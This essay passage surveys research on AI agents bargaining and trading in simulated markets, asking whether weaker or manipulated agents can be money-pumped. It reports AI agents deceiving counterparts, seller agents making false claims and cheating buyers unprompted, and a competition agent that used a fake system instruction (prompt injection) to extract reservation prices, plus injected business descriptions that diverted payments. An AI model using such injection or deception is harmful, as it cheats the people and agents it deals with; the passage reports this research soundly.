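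Anthropic warns that the deals did not happen at random. If Opus agents were also better at finding keen buyers, the figures overstate how much better they haggled. Anthropic's comparison of average prices needs more caution. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that the item-by-item comparison attributes to the buyer's model. The two kinds of pair probably traded different goods. Haiku may also do especially badly against Opus sellers, but the item-by-item comparison could not detect this because it estimates one effect for buyers and one for sellers.

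The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals made by Opus and 4.06 to deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. But 28 people are too few to show that those who got worse deals were indifferent. Anyone might also overlook a couple of dollars on a $12 purchase, whereas a firm's accounts department would notice paying an eighth too much for every shipment.

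### One car at three prices

A simulated market lets researchers set each side's limits in advance. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, collected 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and property) with their list prices, and had GPT-4o estimate what each one cost the seller. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller's agent knew the cost. The buyer's agent was told to get the lowest price it could and reject anything over its budget, while the seller's agent was told to get the highest price it could and never sell below cost. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself. They bargained over 50 of the products at five budget levels, from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the list price, and each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

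OpenAI's o3 bargained best overall, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the nine models, bargained worst. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers got average discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart, but when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the gap between the best and worst sellers was 14.9 points.

Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, bargain with itself and with weaker models. They compared the pairings on the 39 negotiations that all of them completed. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents agreed on an average discount of 6.11% from the list price. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the discount fell to 2.99%, and when GPT-3.5 was the seller, it rose to 17.35%.

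One of the products, a Toyota Camry, shows what these discounts do to the surplus. Its list price is $26,995 and its estimated cost to the seller is $21,596. Suppose the buyer would pay up to the list price, because other dealers sell the car for that. The buyer's reservation price is then $26,995 and the seller's is $21,596, so the surplus is $5,399. At a price p the buyer gains 26,995 − p and the seller gains p − 21,596. Applying the average discounts to this one car gives:

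| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | $25,346 | $1,649 | $3,750 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | $26,188 | $807 | $4,592 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | $22,311 | $4,684 | $715 |

Zhu and colleagues report the losses as a share of the price. They calculate that weak buyers paid about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and that weak sellers earned 9.5% less on average and 14.13% less in the worst case. These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because most of the price of a car covers what it cost the dealer. In the table, using GPT-3.5 cuts the owner's gain by half when it buys and by four fifths when it sells.

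Yet every gain in the table is positive. If the owner of the GPT-3.5 buyer bought ten Camrys this way, he would pay $8,420 more than an owner with the stronger agent, but he would still be $8,070 better off than if he had refused every deal. Further purchases on these terms would add to that gain. So an agent that keeps within its reservation price is not being money-pumped, however little of the surplus it wins.

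An agent that holds to one limit also cannot lose money by buying a car from a counterpart and selling it back. If the car is worth v to the agent, it will buy only at some price p ≤ v and sell only at some price q ≥ v, so q ≥ p. An agent that bought at $26,188 and sold at $22,311 would lose $3,877 and have no car. In the table, those prices belong to two different owners, one who values the car at the list price and one who values it at cost. To make both trades for a single owner whose circumstances had not changed, the agent would need two limits for the same car, and a money pump requires that inconsistency.

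### Which agent is the stronger one?

Opus and Haiku come from the same company, and GPT-3.5 and o3 are several generations apart. It is less obvious who should win when the models are recent and come from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller had ten rounds to agree on a quantity of a product and a total payment. The buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. Both knew each side's discount factor, which set how much value a deal lost for that side with each round of delay. A factor of 0.9 meant a loss of 10% per round.

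Within one model family, the more capable model came out ahead, as in Project Deal. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2% of the surplus when bargaining with a GPT-5.2 seller, while a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3% from a GPT-5-mini seller. GPT-5.2 also earned more as a seller, averaging $931 to GPT-5-mini's $680, partly because it held out longer.

Liang and Xu conclude that a more capable model reliably makes deals more valuable in total but does not reliably win a larger share from another company's model. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7% of the surplus when it bought from the other two companies' best models and kept 47.9% when it sold to them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 61.2% when it bought from Gemini-3-Pro but kept only 27.3% as a seller. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer took 91.4%. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.93 between bargaining strength and scores on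 MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The two results are compatible if general ability determines the shares when models differ widely in ability, and their particular habits determine the shares when the difference is small.

The discount factors mattered more than the choice of company. In the negotiations between companies, the buyer's share rose from 46.1% when the seller was more patient to 80.6% when the buyer was. The corresponding shares in Liang and Xu's game-theoretic benchmark are 13.1% and 91.4%, so the agents split the gains more evenly than the benchmark, and the more patient agent took much less than its position allowed. This helps anyone bargaining from a weak position, but only as long as models keep bargaining this way.

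*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several frontier language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents, which are not language models, took the most surplus, with aggressive offers that the other players often refused. The people and the language models did about equally well.

### What the owner's instructions can do

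Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to be nice, and one asked for a lowball opening offer and hard negotiation. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of selling an item or on the price a buyer paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for that. The agents could follow instructions about manner. One participant asked his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so through an entire negotiation over a bicycle.

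A much larger competition at MIT found that instructions matter a good deal. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues invited 278 participants to write prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same model, so only the prompts differed. The 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations over the price of a table or a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt for warmth (being friendly and sympathetic) and dominance (being assertive and firm).

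Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, though they got slightly worse terms in the multi-issue negotiations that ended in agreement. Dominant agents claimed more of the value but reached an impasse more often. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt demanded ruthless tactics. Its counterparts routinely walked away, so it struggled to claim much value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all and then to get as much value as possible out of the deal, and it did well at both.

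So agents do leave when a counterpart pushes too hard, which makes it harder to exploit the same agent over a series of trades. They may leave less readily when they have nowhere else to go, as Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, warns in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. The competition also cannot show whether agents would learn to avoid a counterpart that had exploited them, because every negotiation was a single encounter.

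One of the best agents at claiming value, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection rather than bargaining skill to extract its counterpart's reservation price. It sent the counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from an opening offer to a best and final one, and falsely assured it that "Inject+Voss" would not see the answers. Whenever the counterpart then proposed something worse for "Inject+Voss" than that final offer, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" In the Camry example, a buyer who had learned the seller's cost could offer $21,600 and leave the seller $4 of the $5,399, which is still slightly better for the seller than no deal. The agent's creator reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

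The contrast with Project Deal probably has two causes. Competitors could test and rewrite their prompts for days, while Anthropic's participants made a few remarks in a short interview. Project Deal also had only 69 participants, who chose their own instructions, so the effect of any one instruction would be hard to detect. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with a 2025 paper by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

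### Mistakes that come closer to incoherence

So far the agents have done badly within their limits. Some also broke them. Zhu and colleagues counted how often a buyer's agent agreed to a price above its budget and how often a seller's agent agreed to a price below cost, as a share of all negotiations:

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
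| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The weakest bargainers broke the most limits, but stronger bargainers did not always stick to them better than weaker ones. GPT-4o-mini kept to its budget better than o3, perhaps partly because it closed fewer deals overall.

An agent that buys above its budget does not always leave its owner worse off. Every breach happened when the budget was below the list price. At the lowest level, the budget for the Camry would be $17,277. An agent that agreed to pay $21,600 would break its instructions and might overdraw its owner's account, but the owner would have a car for 20% less than the list price. A budget limits what the owner can spend, which may be well below what the car is worth to him. He would be worse off than if the agent had refused only if the budget were also his reservation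 price.

Selling below cost is a clear loss, and it happened most when the buyer had very little to spend. In those negotiations, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost almost 18.5% of the time. If an agent with a stated floor of $21,596 sold the Camry for $20,000 under pressure, and would also pay $21,500 to restock it, a counterpart could make $1,500 a round by buying the car and selling it back. This would be a money pump only if the agent gave way in the same manner each time, and Zhu and colleagues did not offer any agent its goods back.

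Overpayment comes closest to what money-pump arguments describe. When the budget was 20% above the list price, some buyers' agents paid more than the list price, even though their instructions included it. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked for the budget early on, the buyer's agent revealed it, and the seller raised its offers towards that number. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models overpaid at least occasionally, but the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never did. The agents that overpaid probably did not prefer higher prices. Buchanan and Foster's models never picked the clearly worse of two portfolios when they saw both at once, and an agent that saw the same car at $26,995 and $28,000 side by side would presumably take the cheaper one. The mistake seems to arise during conversation, where the agent sees one offer at a time.

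Budgets affected ordinary haggling as well. Buyers' agents with the lowest budgets won average discounts nearly 9 points larger than those with the highest, and the agents with the most to spend settled soonest. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps to a budget near the seller's cost can only buy at a large discount. The rest suggests that agents told to get the lowest possible price bargain less hard when they have more to spend, even though the budget is irrelevant to that goal.

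The loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment look more like miscalculation than a sign of inconsistent preferences. Both sides were told to reject any deal with a negative expected profit. When models bargained with themselves, the oldest tier accepted such deals in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the flagships in none. In about four fifths of these contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A buyer can easily make this mistake. Suppose it orders 80 units to sell at $60 each, and demand averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10. It might expect revenue of $4,800. But it can't sell more than 80 units when demand is high and has stock left over when demand is low, so it will sell about 76 on average and take in about $4,561. A contract for $4,700 would then seem to earn $100 but lose $139 on average, and an agent with perfectly consistent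 preferences could still sign it.

Nearly all of these contracts came from the two models that do not reason before they answer. GPT-4o-mini accepted a bad deal in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash, a reasoning model in the same tier, did so in 2.9%. Those two are also among the oldest models in the study, so Liang and Xu do not claim that reasoning alone explains the difference. The flagships also made almost no such errors against each other. Of 1,440 deals between companies, three lost money for one side, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three. Qwen3-Max also lost a large share of the surplus in hundreds of other deals that were profitable for both sides.

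## Can a seller's agent manipulate a buyer's agent in a simulated marketplace?

So far, each agent has bargained over a price with one counterpart. In an open market, a buyer's agent must also choose a seller, so a seller can profit by influencing that choice as well as by haggling. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with agents for both customers and businesses. It tested how well the customers' agents chose, and whether businesses could win orders with false claims or planted instructions. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, which released the software for others to use.

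### A market of 400 agents

The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent receives a request in ordinary language for one to three items, such as dishes, and one or two amenities, such as live music. It doesn't know which businesses can meet the request or what they charge, and the businesses' agents don't know what the customer wants or can pay.

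A purchase takes four steps:

1. The customer's agent writes a search query and receives a list of business names and descriptions.
2. It sends messages to the businesses it chooses, for example to ask whether they have live music.
3. The businesses' agents answer with messages or with proposals, which list items, quantities and prices.
4. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

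Businesses cannot start a conversation. They can influence a buyer only through their descriptions and their replies.

Bansal and colleagues measured each customer's utility from a purchase as

U = V × F − P

where P is the price and F is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity requested, and 0 otherwise. V is the value of a fully satisfactory order, which they set at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas with outdoor seating and live music, and the average price of the plate is $10.99. A satisfactory order is then worth $21.98 to her. If her agent pays $10 to a restaurant with both amenities, she gains $11.98. If it pays $10 to a restaurant without live music, she loses $10, and would have been better off buying nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

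### More options, worse purchases

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* compares the agents with simple rules for choosing a business. The best possible rule picks the cheapest business that meets every requirement. It gives a total welfare of about 2,200, or $22 per customer, according to the charts in the web summary.

Under ideal search, each customer's agent received the three businesses that best matched its request, and only had to question them and choose. The best models came close to the maximum. Under realistic search, the agents had to write their own queries and read pages of ten results. The proprietary models did worse, but they still beat both picking at random among businesses with the right items and picking the cheapest of those without checking amenities. They did not beat picking at random among businesses that met every requirement.

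Bansal and colleagues then varied how many results each realistic search returned. The figures below are from Microsoft's summary.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

GPT-5 may have fallen further, to about 1,100, since the paper reports a 44% loss. It ran with minimal reasoning, so the figures probably understate what it could do.

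Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw, and Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting unsuitable businesses compounds agents' tendency to accept early proposals, because it makes those early proposals more likely to be poor.

### The first offer usually wins

In a separate test, the team recorded whether customers' agents paid for the first, second or third proposal they received. In the results Microsoft charted, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-4B paid for the first every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7% and GPT-OSS-20B 80%. The preference for the first proposal was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. It paid for the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Across models, Bansal and colleagues estimate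 that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

The size of that advantage is uncertain. Each of these shares is a multiple of 1/15, which suggests about 15 purchases per model and setting. One more purchase from the third business could halve the ratio, though it would not reverse the advantage.

Order in the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in different positions, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Only Qwen3-4B strongly favored the business listed last. The advantage therefore came from replying quickly, which a business can control.

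Taking the first of the three proposals hurts the customer only if a later one is better. Suppose one restaurant immediately asks $20 for the flautas, while another would have asked $10 a minute later. The customer gains $1.98 instead of $11.98. The cheaper restaurant also gains nothing from its lower price, because the agent pays before seeing it. If most buyers' agents behaved like this, a seller would have little reason to charge less than the most a buyer would accept, and Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would compete on speed instead. They did not observe this, since the businesses in their market did not learn from past sales.

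The bias that Bansal and colleagues call anchoring looks more like stopping early. Anchoring usually means that the first number mentioned pulls later numbers towards it, and language models show this tendency too. In the negotiations of *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), higher opening prices from the seller generally led to higher final prices, and prices were lower when the buyer made the first offer. In the simulated auctions of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer influenced the opening offers of agents on the other side. A seller that replies first with a high price could benefit from both tendencies, because the buyer's agent may accept at once or, if it haggles, may do so from a worse starting point.

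The paper suggests that the bias may be a deep limitation of current models, because every model showed it, but there is some evidence that training can reduce it. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent with three buyers, who all opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never discovered that another buyer had a budget of $40.11. After training with rewards for good deals, it quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three and compared their answers before choosing one. These are single transcripts, and the agent was selling, not buying, but they suggest that an agent can learn to treat a first offer as uninformative.

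### Fake awards and planted instructions

For the manipulation test, the team gave some businesses dishonest descriptions and used honest ones as a control. They tried five tactics:

- False authority, such as invented awards and certifications.
- Social proof, such as invented reviews and customer numbers.
- Loss aversion, in the form of frightening claims about competitors.
- Basic prompt injection, which disguises a sentence in the description as an instruction to choose that business.
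- Strong prompt injection, which presents the instruction as an emergency and accuses rival businesses of serious wrongdoing.

The first three tactics are meant to persuade the customer's agent, and the last two are meant to make it obey. The team counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

| Model | Released | Effect of persuasion | Effect of prompt injection |
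|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Small | Small |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | Small | Strong version diverted some payments |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Diverted some payments | Diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | August 2025 | Diverted more payments | Diverted all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | July 2025 | Diverted more payments | Diverted all payments |

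The paper names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model most resistant to manipulation. The text of Microsoft's summary names Claude Sonnet 4, but the summary's chart shows Sonnet 4.5, so the paper is probably right. Qwen3-14B rarely managed to pay anyone, so we can't learn anything about manipulation from its results.

GPT-OSS-20B was far easier to manipulate than GPT-4.1 despite coming out four months later, so release dates do not explain the pattern. It is a small model that anyone can run cheaply, and a firm that wants an agent for thousands of minor purchases may well choose one like it.

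An award isn't evidence that a restaurant has live music, so an agent that keeps to the customer's requirements can ignore it. Comparing offers is a different skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every manipulation but still paid for the first proposal 93.3% of the time, so an honest seller could have profited from it by replying quickly and charging a high price.

### Newer models and stranger tactics

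All the models in that test are now at least a year old. Some of the same researchers asked whether testing with familiar tactics had made newer models look safer than they are. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reduced the market to one buyer and one seller, and this time the buyer did the manipulating. The seller has ten coffee beans that it values at $4 each, and the buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. They have five turns to agree on a price. Any price between $4 and $8 benefits both, and either side can walk away.

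GPT-5 played both roles in 1,000 games without special instructions, and every result fell within the range that benefits both sides. Huang and colleagues then had a language model read 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of them unrelated to trade, and turn each into about 12 bargaining strategies. The roughly 30,000 strategies included claims that an invented treaty capped the price of beans, that an emergency would soon make them worthless, and that the buyer's payment software could not go above $2.

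| Seller's model | Games in which the seller lost money |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 (version 5.1) | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

A seller that accepts $2 a bean for all ten receives $20 for goods it values at $40. The models handled ordinary pressure well, which Huang and colleagues attribute to how often it appears in training data. They suspect the stranger stories worked because the models had learned no response to them.

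The rates for Gemini and GPT-5 are averages over a large pool of strategies, most of which presumably never work. An exploiter could test them in private and use only the one that worked most often. Huang and colleagues do not report how often their best strategies worked when repeated, a figure that would matter more to an exploiter than the average.

Microsoft then tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers' agents, each bargaining with a seller's agent that ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* scores each deal by the share of the surplus that the buyer obtains:

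score = (buyer's reservation price − price) ÷ (buyer's reservation price − seller's reservation price)

If the buyer will pay at most $500 for a laptop and the seller will accept no less than $300, a sale at $480 scores 0.1. The seller's opening price was always above the buyer's maximum, so the buyer's agent had to bargain. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but all four models scored close to zero. GPT-4.1 made little effort in 95% of its negotiations. The other three usually gathered the relevant information and made counter-offers, but still got a poor result about 90% of the time. Explicit advice to advocate for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12, or $24 on the laptop, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

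Microsoft also used manipulative sellers, some of them with the whimsical tactics. The buyers' agents sometimes refused to deal with them, and when they did deal, they scored about as badly as they had against ordinary sellers. The similar scores are weak evidence of resistance, because ordinary sellers had already taken almost everything. Any price above the buyer's reservation price also counts as zero, so a buyer who lost money gets the same score as one who barely broke even.

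This benchmark does not repeat the first-offer test, because each buyer faced only one seller. Nobody appears to have repeated that test with models released in 2026. The closest result is in *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as buyers. Each buyer received a question about an Amazon product or an Instagram account and had to choose one of ten real data tools, seeing only a short description of each. The team had already run every tool, so it knew which ones could answer each question.

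With the vendors' own descriptions, the buyers chose a tool that could answer 87–89% of the Amazon questions. Seller agents then rewrote the descriptions over 19 rounds. In the worst case, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the sellers' model, false claims accumulated until the descriptions were nearly identical. The buyers' success fell to about 30%, against 28% for a random choice, and they picked the first tool on the list 61–79% of the time. Four tools that could answer almost nothing had never been chosen before, but now received between 867 and 1,926 of the 7,200 choices in each market. Nobody had told the sellers to exaggerate, and the next section explains how this happened.

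The buyers in that experiment were among the most capable models available, but they could not question a seller or test a tool. Each question came in a new session, so a buyer that had just chosen a useless tool could not remember to avoid it. A buyer can dismiss an invented award as irrelevant to its request, but it needs evidence to reject a false claim that a tool supplies exactly what it wants. Tang and colleagues propose that the platform publish records of what each tool returns, and cite work in which warnings alone had little effect on buyers.

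A market that lasts for weeks gives dishonest sellers more ways to profit. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran second-hand markets of 100 agents that could list goods, negotiate, arrange delivery and rate one another. After 30 simulated days, they ran the markets for another week with 20 of the agents using the model under test. In some versions, they told these 20 to exploit other traders.

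Wang and colleagues measured how often both sides confirmed a deal as complete although the seller did not have the item or had overstated its condition. This happened in 15.4% of the sellers' agreed deals under ordinary instructions and 33.4% under instructions to exploit. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the latter share reached 55.5%. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week, mostly because sellers sold items they never had. The buyers mostly ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini, so outdated models do not explain the result. However, buyers had limited ways to check what they were buying, because there was no inspection step for shipped goods.

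### Does first-offer bias or prompt injection amount to a money pump?

Both weaknesses are useful to an exploiter. The table compares them with what the first section found that a real exploiter needs.

| Requirement | First-offer bias | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Stable inconsistency | A stable habit, but no preference cycle | None needed |
| A way to find it | Reply quickly and see who accepts | Test the planted text on the same model in private |
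| Motive | Ordinary profit | Profit, and willingness to cheat |
| Repeated access | Every new purchase | Every agent that reads the description |
| Gain above cost | At most the surplus, if the order fits the request | Up to everything the agent can spend |
| A victim who does not walk away | Leaves if the price exceeds its limit | Stays until its owner steps in |

First-offer bias is more interesting for the money-pump argument because nobody has to lie. A seller could earn an extra $10 on every plate of flautas by replying first. But the customer who pays $20 still gains $1.98 each time. Like the owner of the weak agent buying Camrys, she gets a poor share of the surplus but is not being money-pumped.

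She paid $20 for something she could have had for $10, but her agent did not know about the cheaper offer, so this is not equivalent to paying for what she could have had for free. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences might also accept the first proposal if it expected the others to be no cheaper or expected to lose by waiting. An agent that saw both offers and still paid $20 would be harder to defend, but the first-offer test did not show whether any agent would do that.

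The bias can cause an outright loss when the first proposal lacks something the customer required, which may partly explain why welfare falls when search results are longer. In these cases the agent has failed to check the order. A rule requiring it to collect three proposals and compare each with the request would help without changing its preferences.

Prompt injection is further from the money-pump argument, because a hijacked agent is not acting on its owner's preferences at all. An exploiter who can order an agent to pay also doesn't need a preference cycle, since a direct order gets the same money faster than a series of small exchanges.

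The coffee seller in Huang and colleagues' game comes closer to incoherence than either of these. The buyer claimed that his software could not pay more than $2, but the seller could have kept a bean that it valued at $4, so selling was a mistake even if the claim had been true. A seller that believed beans would soon be worthless, by contrast, would have been right to sell. As with the Camry sold below cost, an exploiter could turn this into a money pump only if the agent would buy the beans back for more than $2 and then fall for the same claim again. The game allowed only sales by the seller, so it could not test for that.

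## Do AI agents cheat each other without being told to?

Researchers built most of the cheating described in the last section into their experiments, including the planted instructions and the coffee buyer's strange stories. A money pump needs an exploiter with a motive, and these experiments can't show that a market of AI agents would produce such an exploiter by itself.

In two studies, agents cheated without being told to. Some second-hand sellers in the markets of Wang and colleagues cheated under ordinary instructions, and the tool sellers of Tang and colleagues gradually began making false claims as they rewrote their tools' descriptions. The tool buyers had no way to catch these claims, so sellers could use them to win orders without penalty.

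Judging such cases depends heavily on what the agents were told. Researchers usually tell an agent to maximise profit and then put it in a market where cheating is profitable, so the agent isn't ordered to cheat, but it doesn't choose freely either.

### Five weaknesses of a reputation system

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, ran a market of ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds, with GPT-4o as every agent. A high-quality item cost its seller $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality item cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. The advertised quality set the price, and buyers discovered the true quality only after paying. An honest sale earned the seller $4 for a high-quality item and $1 for a low-quality one, while a low-quality item advertised as high quality earned $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. Buyers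 could give the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which later buyers would see.

Lei and colleagues told each seller that its "sole objective" was to maximise its total profit, and that it could advertise any quality regardless of what it had made. They did not tell sellers to cheat, but their examples of how to calculate profit included a low-quality item sold as high quality, so no seller had to come up with the idea itself.

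To detect intent to exploit, the researchers interviewed every seller in every round about five known weaknesses of reputation systems. Each question described an opportunity and offered two answers, one exploitative and one honest. The sellers did not remember these interviews, so the questions could not influence their later trading. The table gives the average share of exploitative answers over five runs of the market.

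| Weakness | How a seller can use it | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Cheat in the last round, when ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Re-entry | Shed bad ratings by returning under a new identity | 63.4% |
| Initial window | Cheat at the start, before buyers have any ratings to go on | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Earn a good name on cheap sales, then exploit it | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Cheat while the latest bad ratings are still hidden | 16.2% |

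Lei and colleagues conclude that every seller planned to cheat at the end of the game, based on answers to a hypothetical question that asked sellers to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would be deleted. The re-entry question stated that the seller had collected many bad reviews through past fraud, whether or not this was true. The question on value imbalance asked about cutting prices, which sellers in this market could not do. The answers show which excuses for cheating GPT-4o finds acceptable, but they are weaker evidence of what it was planning.

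The sellers cheated much less than they said they would. Low-quality items advertised as high quality made up 26% of listings in the results on intent, but only 13% (about 46 of 357) in the comparison of market rules. Lei and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from separate sets of runs. Sellers used the option to return with a clean reputation about 11 times per run, or roughly once each. In the comparison of market rules, the sellers together made an average of at least 13 high-quality items in every round, including the last, so they did not all switch to low quality at the end.

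The sellers also passed up most of the money they could have made by cheating. Each could spend $18 a round on production, enough for nine low-quality items. Selling all nine as high quality would have earned $54, compared with $16 from selling four high-quality items honestly. Buyers had more than enough money to buy every item, and they did, so no seller lost a sale because of bad ratings. A seller that cared only about profit would therefore have cheated on every item from the first round. If all ten sellers had done this, they would have made $5,400 in total. They actually made $1,234, less than the $1,600 they could have made by selling only high-quality items honestly. They may have been cautious because their instructions warned that buyers had limited budgets and might prefer sellers with good ratings.

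Financial pressure did not make the sellers less honest. In further runs, Lei and colleagues posted alarming notices, such as one about a loan payment due in seven days, in a channel the sellers shared. Sales of falsely advertised items fell from about 46 per run to between 7 and 10. The sellers could also talk to each other in these runs, so it's unclear which change reduced the cheating. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a more capable model might have detected how much profit it was missing.

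### Paying for a repair nobody can check

Lei and colleagues' buyers found out what they had bought, but the buyer of a credence good may never learn whether he needed what he paid for. Suppose a driver takes a noisy car to a garage, where the mechanic tightens a bolt and charges for a new gearbox. The noise stops, as it would have with a new gearbox, so the driver has no reason to suspect fraud. Medical and legal services can be credence goods for the same reason.

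Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with GPT-5.1, using a design economists had already tried on people. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and gains $10 if the seller solves it. The big treatment costs the seller $6 and solves either problem, while the small one costs $2 and solves only small problems. Sellers first post a price for each treatment. A buyer who chooses a seller must accept the treatment and pay what the seller charges, and a buyer who stays out gets $1.60.

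A seller can cheat by giving the small treatment for a big problem, giving the big treatment for a small problem, or giving the small treatment and charging for the big one. The buyer notices the first because the problem remains. The other two solve the problem, so they look like honest service.

Erlei and Meub called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" and avoided morally loaded words. They asked each agent to act as a participant, find a strategy and plan ahead, and reminded sellers that they had no legal obligation to solve a buyer's problem. Some sellers were also told to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the total payoff of both. The sellers given no objective are the best test in this section of whether agents cheat without being told to.

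When agents met only once, sellers given no objective always intended to provide the small treatment and charge for the big one, just as sellers told to maximise their own payoff did.

However, the sellers earned nothing, because their prices kept all buyers away. They charged $8 on average for the big treatment. A buyer who expected to pay that and have only small problems solved would lose $3 on average (half of $10, minus $8). Self-interested sellers should have competed the price down to $3, at which a buyer who expects fraud still gains $2, more than by staying out.

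Sellers told to maximise the total payoff made the opposite mistake of charging too little to cover their costs, though no one tricked them into it. They attracted nearly every buyer and hardly ever cheated, but over 16 rounds the four sellers in a market lost about $60 between them, while the four buyers gained about $405.

When trading was repeated, the buyers came back. Sellers lowered their prices over the first few rounds, and in markets where sellers maximised their own payoff, nearly all buyers took part from the fourth round on. The sellers kept cheating. Buyers could see their own past payoffs, and in some markets sellers kept the same name throughout, so a buyer could tell which sellers had left its problem unsolved. In those markets, the four buyers earned about $55 in total over 16 rounds, compared with the $102 they would have earned by staying out.

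A buyer whose big problems always go unsolved gains $5 on average before paying, so any price above $3.40 leaves it worse off than staying out. These buyers paid $4.11 on average. They seem to have judged that a price was low without considering what the seller would do for it. They also kept coming back despite a record of their losses, which is one of the hardest things for an exploiter to find in a victim. But the buyers may have had consistent preferences and only misjudged their chance of getting a proper repair, so Erlei and Meub's sellers were not running a money pump.

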